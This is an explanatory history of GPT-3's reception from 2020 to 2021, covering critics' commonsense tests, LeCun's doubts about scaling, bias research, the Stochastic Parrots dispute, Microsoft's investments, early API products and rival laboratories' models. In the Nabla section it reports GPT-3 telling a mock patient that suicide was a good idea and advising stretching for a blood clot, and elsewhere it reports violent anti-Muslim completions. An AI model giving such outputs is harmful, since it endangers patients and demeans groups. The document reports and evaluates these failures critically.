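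Other replies were more confident. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong user had GPT-3 answer, as the physicist Stephen Hawking, questions that GPT-2 had answered badly when Marcus tested it. GPT-3 answered them all well, and the user was "pretty convinced" that Marcus was wrong. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that GPT-3's mistakes in the magazine article were linguistic, and he expected another tenfold increase in data to fix them.

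The first reruns of the tests on newer versions of GPT-3 came in 2022. In March, the economist Gary Smith got sensible answers to the table and lemonade prompts and concluded that about 40 contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, repeated his accusation and then added a correction. OpenAI had denied the accusation, and Smith had accepted that he was mistaken. The contractors had helped produce examples that OpenAI used to fine-tune a new version of the model.

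In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander (2022) then ran the six published prompts on a recent version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He argued that critics keep naming tasks they say pattern-matching cannot do, and that a bigger pattern-matcher does them a year or two later. He added that this did not prove Marcus wrong about what real intelligence requires. The result was also not clear evidence that a bigger model does better, because OpenAI had changed how it trained the model.

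Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Their own records support them, since GPT-3 had already passed two of the six prompts in 2020 at the other setting. They ran 80 prompts and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The share of successes had risen only from 45% to 50%, though the answers were much less bizarre. Some answers had got worse. Given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

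However, those percentages do not compare like with like. The 2020 figure combines both settings, while in 2022 Davis and Marcus used only a fairly random one. Their lists begin with biological and physical reasoning, and the first 21 prompts that they tried in all three ways give a different picture:

| Version and setting | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020, temperature zero | 14 | 0 | 7 |
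| 2020, more random | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 2022, more random | 8 | 4 | 9 |

At the random settings, successes rose from 2 to 8, a larger improvement than the totals show. But the 2020 version had succeeded 14 times at a temperature of zero, so many of its apparent failures of common sense came from picking less probable words. The sample is small, and the marking was strict. Davis and Marcus failed one 2022 answer, about eating soup without a spoon, only because it suggested asking for a fork.

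In 2023 a LessWrong user gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's post, the six from the magazine and nine that GPT-2 had failed. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. Commenters suspected that its training text included Marcus's well-known examples, but one of them reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Davis's list of his own tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, includes no run of the 2020 prompts after June 2022. By July 2025 he was testing newer systems on school and undergraduate mathematics and on pictures of objects with unusual parts.

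Marcus and Davis were therefore right that GPT-3 was unreliable, but if they took these particular mistakes as signs of a permanent limit, they were wrong. They had pointed out that language technology still could not handle one of their six prompts, which came from a 1972 doctoral thesis, but it could do so less than three years later.

### Aeroplanes to the Moon

On 27 October 2020 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and another founder of modern neural network research, wrote on Facebook that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the Moon. Such aeroplanes might beat altitude records, he wrote, but going to the Moon "will require a completely different approach", as reported in The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020). He found GPT-3 entertaining and "perhaps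 mildly useful as a creative help". Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post* quotes another passage, in which he called GPT-3's knowledge of the world "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality" because it came only from the statistics of text.

No aeroplane can reach the Moon, however large, because its wings and engines need air. LeCun's comparison expresses his belief that language models have a similar limit, but it is not evidence that they do. To show that, he would have needed results from models of several sizes, and he pointed only to a test of GPT-3.

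Nabla, a medical technology company, had run the test. Two of LeCun's former Facebook colleagues had helped to found it, and he had read a draft of the results. A doctor, an engineer and a product manager described them in Nabla's *Doctor GPT-3*, which shares its main title with the newsletter article from July but is a different piece. They tried six tasks, in rough order of medical risk:

| Task | What GPT-3 did |
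|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | Offered 7 pm, although the patient had set a 6 pm limit |
| Checking insurance | Found the $10 charge for an X-ray in a four-page table, but could not add up the charges for several examinations |
| Mental health support | Told a mock patient that suicide was a good idea, and elsewhere suggested recycling as a way to relieve stress |
| Summarising medical documents | Oversimplified dangerously and had trouble linking causes to consequences |
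| Answering medical questions | Gave one right and one wrong answer in the published examples, with no references that a doctor could check |
| Diagnosis | Ignored a girl's fever and invented a rash, and in another case missed a blood clot in the lung |

*GPT-3 Is No MD* reports that GPT-3 recommended stretching for a blood clot, an emergency that can kill within hours. Nabla's team also found that at a high temperature setting, the model could give opposite answers to the same question.

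The team published one or two examples of each task and did not say how many conversations they had tried, so their article gives no failure rates. The missing rates hardly matter for a medical product, because one recommendation of suicide is enough to keep it away from patients. OpenAI agreed, and its guidelines already listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. LeCun complained that people had "completely unrealistic expectations", a remark Robitzki also quotes in *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3*. The test was good evidence against those expectations.

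It did not support his claim about scaling. Nabla's team blamed GPT-3's lack of medical expertise on the way OpenAI had trained it, but they had "no doubt" that language models would improve quickly, and expected this to help with the tasks they had tested. In March 2023 Nabla launched an assistant that used GPT-3 to turn consultations into notes for doctors. That month, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that GPT-4 beat the pass mark on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. Exam questions are more clearly defined than real patients' cases, but GPT-4 had no special medical training, which Nabla's team had thought GPT-3 needed.

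LeCun did not change his mind, even as his employer built large language models. He restated the argument in 2022, and The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* summarised his view that the models' limitations are not technical. At the end of 2025 he left to start a company that develops world models, which are systems that learn to predict how physical surroundings change. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, a co-founder of Nabla.

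Whether later models have refuted LeCun depends on what counts as a different approach. GPT-3's successors are larger, but developers have also trained them on images, on human judgements and on problems whose answers a computer can check. LeCun's supporters can call those additions the different approach he asked for, while believers in scaling can call them improvements to the old one. OpenAI had warned in its GPT-3 paper that models trained only to predict text would probably run into limits. LeCun differed mainly in thinking that the limits were close and that the next system would have little in common with GPT-3.

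### Bias, cost and parrots

In July 2020 Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, posted screenshots on Twitter from a website that had GPT-3 write a tweet about any word a visitor chose. GPT-3 had produced offensive stereotypes from words such as "Jews", "black" and "women". Pesenti called GPT-3 creative but unsafe, and wanted more progress on responsible AI before anyone put such models into products. Sam Altman answered that OpenAI shared the concern, which was partly why it had started with a limited test and reviewed applications before they went live.

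Pesenti worked for a competitor and had picked his examples, so the screenshots showed that GPT-3 could write such things but not how often it did. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (January 2021), Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions involved violence. When they asked it to complete analogies, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%.

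The 66% applies to one phrase, and with 100 tries it could be off by about nine points either way. The comparison between religions is more informative, because only the name of the group changed in the prompt, and violent completions were much rarer for the other groups. Abid and his co-authors also tried putting a short compliment to Muslims before the phrase. The six most effective adjectives reduced violent completions to 20%, still more than for any other group they tested.

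Further training changed this more than compliments did. Babak Hemmatian and Lav Varshney repeated the experiment on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022). They found few violent completions and only a very weak difference between religions. But when they replaced the names of the religions with common personal names, such as typically Muslim ones, violent completions became more frequent and the difference between religions grew. The fine-tuning had apparently corrected the response to the best-known prompt more than the underlying association. The original figure therefore doesn't describe later models, though the same kind of problem can persist in a less obvious form.

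The broadest criticism came in March 2021 with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper was about large language models in general, with GPT-3 as one of several examples.

Bender and her co-authors began with carbon emissions, citing an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training project had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that the benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, while others bear the damage. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives to suffer environmental harm from English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

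In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the estimate was 88 times too high for the project in question. They also put the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. The earlier paper had therefore used a bad example, but it had not exaggerated how much the largest models emitted.

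Its second argument was that a very large collection of text is not a representative one. OpenAI had chosen some of GPT-3's training pages because Reddit users had linked to them, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. A model trained on such text will reproduce the views of the people who write most online. The paper proposed collecting only as much data as a team can carefully select and document.

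The third argument extended the one about the octopus. According to the paper, a language model strings together pieces of language based on how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning", and so is a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text written by people. They may therefore trust false statements, and propagandists can use a model to produce convincing text cheaply.

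Most of these harms do not depend on whether a model understands anything. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can write more persuasive propaganda and may cost more to train. Evidence that later models reason well counts against the parrot description but does not resolve the complaints about data and cost.

Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, published a reply to the paper in January 2021, when drafts were already circulating. He agreed with much of it but thought it was wrong to focus on model size, because smaller models also learn biases from badly documented data. He also found it one-sided because it contained little about the benefits of large models. He was right that size does not create these biases, but it does make them harder to deal with, because nobody can read through hundreds of billions of words of training data.

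By then the paper was famous for the dispute it had caused at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led the team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said that it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who was the head of Google's AI research and later co-wrote the emissions study with Patterson, wrote that the paper ignored relevant work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

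The dispute brought the paper far more readers than an academic conference would have, but it did not slow the growth in computing. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The agency expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

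## Microsoft, developers and start-ups, 2020 to 2021

Businesses only had to find out whether GPT-3 could do a job well and cheaply enough for somebody to pay for it, not whether it understood language. Microsoft had more money at stake than any other company, and had made its first large investment in OpenAI a year before the GPT-3 paper.

### What Microsoft had decided before GPT-3

Much of the evidence about Microsoft comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft over the laboratory's conversion into a business. A jury in Oakland, California, rejected the claims on 18 May 2026 because Musk had filed them too late, and did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The emails and memos are the most useful exhibits, since Microsoft's executives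 wrote them at the time. But they are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support its case, as the technology news site GeekWire pointed out. The testimony is weaker evidence, because the witnesses were recalling events years later and their company was a defendant.

Microsoft's leaders were at first unimpressed by OpenAI. From 2016 they sold it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In August 2017 Altman asked for about $300 million more in computing, at list prices, for a program that played the video game Dota 2. The replies appear in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, though he also thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams. Harry Shum, who led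 AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough" towards artificial general intelligence. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, worried mainly that OpenAI would move to Amazon, complain about Microsoft and then invent something important. Microsoft refused the request, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

By June 2019 Nadella wanted to invest in OpenAI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to him in an email that the interesting thing about OpenAI and Google's two AI laboratories was "the scale of their ambition", which was driving the design of everything from chips to data centres (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Scott had looked into the gap between Microsoft and Google in training models and become "very, very worried" (also quoted in Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Nadella forwarded the email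 to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal.

Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, Scott warned in their memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and lacked the experience and talent to catch up safely on its own. He also wanted a customer whose demands on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would show the company what to build, as Google's own researchers already did for Google.

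Nadella gave a further reason in his deposition, saying that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches, while Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to do its own work. This is plausible, since OpenAI had announced GPT-2 four months before the email. But it is also the reason that would be easiest to remember after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had succeeded, and the 2019 documents are more about Google.

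The companies announced the deal in July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to provide its cloud computing. Within six months they had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so the model cannot have been the reason for Microsoft's first $1 billion.

### An exclusive licence with other customers

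On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it was "teaming up with OpenAI to exclusively license GPT-3". Both companies said that OpenAI would keep selling access through its API, and OpenAI (2020), whose own announcement does not contain the word "exclusive", told customers that the deal would not affect them. The licence was exclusive in that only Microsoft got access to the code, according to Engadget's *Microsoft licenses the breakthrough natural language AI GPT-3*, which took this detail from The Verge. Microsoft could put the model directly into its own products, while other customers could use it only through the API.

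Musk tweeted that this seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Nadella raised the complaint at a meeting that October, where executives discussed the impression that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI. Most of Microsoft's power over OpenAI came from the 2019 agreement. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the investors' money in OpenAI's new profit-making arm, which gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes of structure. It had also bought a commercial licence. The 2020 announcement extended that relationship to GPT-3, a model that people outside the two companies now wanted.

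### Tens of thousands of developers, 300 products

OpenAI said in the same announcement that the API had received "tens of thousands of applications". These must have been requests for access, because six months later OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted only a little over 300 applications in the other sense, products that used GPT-3. The two numbers are easy to confuse, and OpenAI's other usage figures also need some care:

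| Date | OpenAI's figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Tens of thousands of applications | Requests for access | How many OpenAI approved |
| March 2021 | Over 300 applications | Products using GPT-3 | Their users, income and survival |
| March 2021 | Tens of thousands of developers | People building on the API | How many released anything |
| March 2021 | 4.5 billion words a day | Text generated | Whether anyone kept it or paid for it |
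| November 2021 | Tens of thousands of developers | People building on the API | Any growth since March |

The daily word count is perhaps the least informative of these figures. It includes rejected drafts, and Max Woolf had found 60 to 70% of GPT-3's jokes unusable. It also gives almost no idea of OpenAI's income, because the company sold several sizes of model at very different prices. The Next Web reported the first price plans, which took effect in October 2020. One cost $100 a month for two million tokens, or about 1.4 million words, plus eight cents for each additional thousand tokens.

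According to The Decoder, until September 2022 OpenAI charged $0.06 per thousand tokens for the largest model, Davinci, and $0.0008 for the smallest, Ada. At 0.7 words per token, 4.5 billion words a day is about 6.4 billion tokens. At those prices, OpenAI would have earned about $141 million a year if all the tokens had come from Davinci, or $1.9 million if they had all come from Ada.

The true figure was probably well below the upper one. Business 2 Community, citing the news site The Information, gives OpenAI's revenue for 2022 as $28 million. Unless usage collapsed after March 2021, much of the text must have come from the cheaper models or sold for less than the list price. Expenses were far higher than revenue. Woo and Efrati, citing three people who knew the accounts, reported the 2022 loss in *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*. If the loss had doubled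 from the year before, OpenAI lost roughly $270 million in 2021, the first full year in which it sold GPT-3.

### Advertisements, customer complaints and news archives

Jasper, a copywriting service, was one of the first start-ups to earn a lot of money from GPT-3. Its founders had been running Proof, a company that sold website add-ons meant to make a business look more credible. According to Contrary Research, Proof stopped growing in October 2020, and the founders laid off half the team and began experimenting with GPT-3. In January 2021 they launched Jasper, then named Conversion.ai, which helped customers write Facebook and Google advertisements from templates.

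Advertising suited the model well because the texts are short, marketers want several versions anyway, and a person reads them before they appear. The texts were also cheap to produce. OpenAI charged for both the prompt and the continuation, so a 100-word advertisement from Davinci with a 500-token prompt cost about four cents. A customer could generate ten and keep only one for less than 50 cents in total.

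Contrary Research puts Jasper's annual recurring revenue for 2021 at $42.5 million. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of subscription income projected over a year, so a fast-growing company has usually collected much less. Kaul's *Jasper* gives the same figure for the first twelve months and a growth rate of 30% a month. At that rate, customers would have paid about $15 million in the first year. Kaul's *Dave Rogenmoser, CEO and co-founder of Jasper, on the generative AI opportunity* says that annual recurring revenue passed $15 million within six months, so growth seems to have been faster at the start and the true amount paid may be a little higher. These figures come from firms that research private companies for investors, not from audited accounts.

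Even so, Jasper probably took in more in 2022 than OpenAI did from all its customers. It had begun the year with subscriptions worth $42.5 million annually, and Kaul's later estimate was $72 million. The marketers were apparently paying mostly for a convenient product, and OpenAI was charging relatively little for the underlying model. That was good for Jasper only as long as others did not offer the same convenience. Kaul noted that newer start-ups were renting the same models, and put the recurring revenue of one competitor, Copy.ai, at $11 million. Investors still valued Jasper at $1.5 billion, as Rogenmoser (2022) reported that October in *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round*.

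Viable used GPT-3 to pick out themes and feelings in a company's surveys, reviews, support tickets and chat logs, and let the company ask questions about them in ordinary English. If a manager asked what frustrated customers about the checkout page, Viable might answer that the page loaded too slowly and that customers wanted to edit their address and save several payment methods. Nobody had to label thousands of complaints first. A fluent summary could leave out a common complaint or invent one, and a manager would have to read the original comments to notice.

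Algolia, an established search company, combined GPT-3 with its existing technology in Algolia Answers, a product that found the passage in a publisher's archive that answered a reader's question. Algolia reported precision of at least 91% on 2.1 million news articles, and said that it answered complex questions correctly four times as often as with BERT. Those results come from the companies selling the product, and OpenAI's account does not explain how Algolia chose the questions. OpenAI published no revenue figures for Viable or Algolia Answers. Both are among the 300 applications, but Viable built its business on GPT-3, while Algolia's business did not depend on it.

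### AI Dungeon and OpenAI's rules

AI Dungeon was one of the API's first and best-known products, but it was poorly suited to OpenAI's terms. Players typed whatever they wanted to do, and the model continued the story. As the story grew, the game had to send more text with each turn for the model to take account of earlier events. At Davinci's list price, a turn of 1,000 tokens cost six cents, so 100 such turns in an evening cost $6. Latitude, the game's maker, may have paid less or used smaller models, but *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, mentions problems with the cost of GPT-3 between April and June 2021, and with OpenAI's compulsory moderation.

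The moderation did more visible damage. In early 2021 some players produced stories about the sexual abuse of children. Latitude recalls in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed the stories and approached OpenAI, but Utah Business reports that OpenAI raised the matter with Latitude. Latitude agreed that it had to stop the stories. It says that OpenAI let it choose between building a filter in very little time and adopting OpenAI's own, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut the game down if it did neither.

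On 26 April Latitude switched on a hastily built filter without telling its players. The filter blocked many innocent stories, and an automatic system banned some players who had done nothing wrong, some of them over text the model had written. Employees also read players' private stories to check them, which angered players further, and Latitude ended the practice that August. The model itself later proved to be part of the problem, because Latitude had fine-tuned it on stories that contained unsafe material. After removing these stories and training a new version, Latitude concluded that OpenAI's original model had also learned from such material.

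Latitude later changed its main supplier and arranged its software so that it would never again depend on a single one. Its account is an apology to its customers, so the company had some reason to share the blame with OpenAI, but it also blames itself. OpenAI had kept control of GPT-3 by selling access to it, and used that control against material that few people would defend. The same control let OpenAI change, within weeks, what a developer's finished product was allowed to do.

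### GPT-3 in Microsoft's own software

Microsoft took eight months to turn its licence into a product feature. In May 2021, as Microsoft's *From conversation to code* describes, it announced that GPT-3 would help people to use Power Apps, a tool with which office workers build simple business programs. They could now ask for ten orders with "stroller" in the product name, newest first, and GPT-3 would suggest a formula of this kind:

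```
FirstN(Sort(Search('BC Orders', "stroller", "aib_productname"), 'Purchase Date', Descending), 10)
```

Microsoft fine-tuned GPT-3 for the job, as nostalgebraist would have expected. Its engineers also chose a task in which mistakes mattered less. The output had to be a formula, which left less room for offensive text, and the user picked from several suggestions. Someone who could not read the formulas might still pick a wrong one, and Microsoft said users needed to understand the code they were adding.

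Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI services on Azure, said it had been an open question whether such a large model could do useful work at an affordable cost. The first release was too limited to show whether it could. In July 2021, Microsoft still offered the feature only in English and in North America (Microsoft, 2021).

GitHub Copilot attracted more programmers. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, opened it to a limited number of testers on 29 June 2021. Copilot reads the code a programmer is writing and suggests the next line or a whole function. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said the company had been building it with OpenAI "for the last year" (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). The work therefore began around the time the API opened, when Sharif Shameem and others were discovering that GPT-3 could write web pages. Friedman said hundreds of developers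 inside the company were using Copilot every day, but GitHub was still only planning a paid version.

Friedman's timing suggests that GPT-3 helped to start the project, but Copilot ran on Codex, a newer OpenAI model. GitHub (2021) said Codex was significantly better than GPT-3 at writing code, partly because a far larger share of its training text was public source code.

### The end of the waiting list

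On 18 November 2021, seventeen months after the API opened, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list. Any developer in a supported country could now sign up and start experimenting. OpenAI said progress on safety had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. It still reviewed products before launch, and it published a list of forbidden content that included political campaigning, spam and, after the trouble at AI Dungeon, sexual material outside education and health. The company said its system could not yet reliably tell acceptable adult content from harmful content.

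OpenAI did not publish a new count of applications or words, so VentureBeat repeated the figures from March when it reported the change. People outside the company could not tell whether the API had grown a great deal in those eight months.

### What GPT-3 changed at Microsoft

The clearest financial change at Microsoft was a new investment in OpenAI of up to $2 billion, which the companies signed in March 2021 and Microsoft revealed only in January 2023. During the negotiations in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Outsiders who judged Microsoft's confidence in 2021 by its public announcements would have underestimated it.

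The companies had foreseen part of that money before GPT-3, because their 2019 agreement included an option for a second $1 billion. Microsoft's later total of $13 billion is the sum of the first $1 billion, the $2 billion of 2021 and the $10 billion of 2023, so it does not include a separate payment under the option. The 2021 deal therefore probably replaced the option, so at most about $1 billion of the commitment was new. GPT-3 is the obvious explanation for the increase, though Altman's email covers only the terms and does not establish why Microsoft agreed to them.

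In 2018 Nadella's colleagues had doubted that OpenAI would produce anything important. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he worried that OpenAI would become the next Microsoft and Microsoft would become IBM. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up dominating the business. Nadella testified on 11 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and called the investment a "one-way door". GeekWire reported his explanation that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, so it gave OpenAI scarce machines that Microsoft's own researchers wanted. Microsoft kept building large models, including one with the chip company Nvidia, but Nadella testified that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

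Microsoft still wanted proof that OpenAI could sell what it made. Mira Murati, then one of OpenAI's vice presidents, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that revenue before the next investment. Her notes are a secondhand account of what the two men wanted, and Altman had his own reasons to motivate the staff. If the reported revenue of $28 million is right, OpenAI missed the target by almost three-quarters. Microsoft invested the $10 billion anyway in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

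## What rival laboratories said and built by the end of 2021

Gwern Branwen had predicted that few organisations would change course because of GPT-3. The evidence supported him in October 2020, five months after the paper, since no rival had announced a dense model even as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he also wrote that a "critical indicator" would be whether organisations other than "the usual suspects" began building very large models. He listed the usual suspects as Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, the Allen Institute for AI, Google Brain, DeepMind, Facebook and EleutherAI, a group of volunteers.

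### The models that rivals announced

The table lists the main large language models that other developers announced between June 2020 and December 2021. The last column gives the number of months since the GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020.

| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters | Type | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| June 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion | Sparse | 1 |
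| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1.6 trillion | Sparse | 7 |
| April 2021 | PLUG | Alibaba | 27 billion | Dense | 11 |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | Dense | 11 |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Dense | 12 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | Dense | 12 |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1.75 trillion | Sparse | 12 |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Dense | 12 |
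| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Dense | 14 |
| September 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | Dense | 16 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Dense | 16 |
| December 2021 | Research model, unnamed | Anthropic | 52 billion | Dense | 18 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Dense | 18 |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion | Dense | 18 |
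| December 2021 | GLaM | Google | 1.2 trillion | Sparse | 18 |
| December 2021 | Research model, unnamed | Facebook (by then Meta) | 1.1 trillion | Sparse | 19 |

Google announced LaMDA without giving its size, which it published in January 2022.

Only the dense models are comparable with GPT-3. Branwen described a sparse model as more like a few hundred shallow models stuck together, and Facebook's figures support him at least on computation. Its sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters took about as much computation to train as a dense one with 6.7 billion.

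Ten of the eleven dense models were larger than Turing-NLG, and seven were larger than GPT-3. Alibaba was the first to build a larger model than Turing-NLG, almost eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, and Huawei built a larger one than GPT-3 about a week later. AI21's model had three billion more parameters than GPT-3, which was probably deliberate.

The parameter counts that developers announced are better evidence of what they were willing to pay for than of how well their models performed. Huawei's paper reported test scores only for smaller versions of PanGu-α, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that introduced Gopher, noted that Microsoft and Nvidia had so far published only "some tentative performance numbers" for their model. They also compared Gopher with Jurassic-1 on 16 collections of text. Gopher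 predicted eight of them better and seven worse, and tied on one, despite having 100 billion more parameters. The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

A model's announcement date can also be much later than the date it was built. DeepMind, for example, announced Gopher a year after building it.

### Google

Google was building very large models before GPT-3. Its researchers trained a model with 11 billion parameters in 2019. They published the GShard paper 33 days after the GPT-3 paper, too soon for it to have prompted the work.

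Branwen knew about GShard but did not take it as a sign that Google believed in scaling. He thought that Google Brain would "dabble" in such models mostly because it expected to use them in products like Google Translate. That explanation fits GShard, a translation system covering 100 languages, better than it fits Switch Transformer, which Google trained to fill in missing pieces of ordinary web text with no particular product in mind.

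There is some evidence that GPT-3 made people at Google competitive. In 2025 Emily Bender told Quanta Magazine that she came to write the "stochastic parrots" paper with Timnit Gebru after Gebru messaged her on Twitter to ask whether she knew of any papers about the possible harms of ever bigger language models. According to Bender, Gebru saw people around her at Google constantly pushing for larger models and saying, "OpenAI's is bigger. We've got to make ours bigger."

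Bender was recalling, five years later, what somebody else had seen. She does not identify Gebru's colleagues or say whether they controlled any budget. The conversation must have taken place in 2020, because Gebru and Bender had finished a draft before Gebru left Google that December. In its title they asked whether language models can be too big, so somebody at Google was presumably making them bigger. The colleagues were probably thinking of dense models, since GShard already had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3. If Bender's account is roughly right, Branwen was wrong to think that nobody at Google wanted to catch up, though he may have been right about the people in charge.

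Google publicly presented its models as a continuation of its own research. When it announced LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, it traced the work back to a chatbot it had published in January 2020. That chatbot had 2.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as LaMDA. In October 2021 Jeff Dean described Pathways, a planned system in which one model would learn thousands of tasks but use only the relevant parts of its network for each. Two months later, Google reported that GLaM had beaten GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks and had taken about a third as much energy to train.

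Google therefore argued that GPT-3's method was a wasteful way to build a large model. It had held that view since before GPT-3 existed, and it did not dispute that larger models were better. GPT-3 probably sped up Google's work on dense models, the largest of which grew from 11 billion to 137 billion parameters in about a year and a half, but it did not change the company's direction.

### DeepMind

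When Branwen made his count in October 2020, DeepMind was within weeks of training a model larger than GPT-3. He had written that DeepMind would never "bet the company" on one bold project, because Google would keep funding it regardless.

Rae and colleagues collected text over several months of 2020 and finished gathering the web pages in November. They trained Gopher in November and December for 920 hours, or about 38 days, on 4,096 of Google's own chips. This would have cost an outside customer about $7.5 million, since Google charged about $2 an hour per chip. DeepMind shares a parent company with Google and presumably paid less. By the usual estimate, training Gopher took 1.6 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

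Rae had published research on language models before GPT-3, but DeepMind's plan for Gopher seems to have followed OpenAI's closely. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens with a context window of 2,048 tokens, the same figures OpenAI used for GPT-3. They did not publish when DeepMind approved the project. If GPT-3 prompted it, the laboratory finished the model about seven months after reading the paper.

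According to *Is the scaling race finally on*, a later LessWrong post, DeepMind secretly matched or surpassed GPT-3 within the year. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until 8 December 2021, by which time five other developers had announced dense models larger than GPT-3. Because of such delays, public lists of models, like the one above or Branwen's count in October 2020, lag behind what laboratories believed. The delay also makes it harder to argue that DeepMind built Gopher for publicity.

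In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues credited OpenAI's GPT-3 with realising in practice the gains that researchers had predicted from scale, with "unprecedented generation quality". The paper's 80 authors include Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Rae told journalists at a press briefing that language models were "not an area that has plateaued", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind Tests the Limits of Large AI Language Systems With 280-Billion-Parameter Model*.

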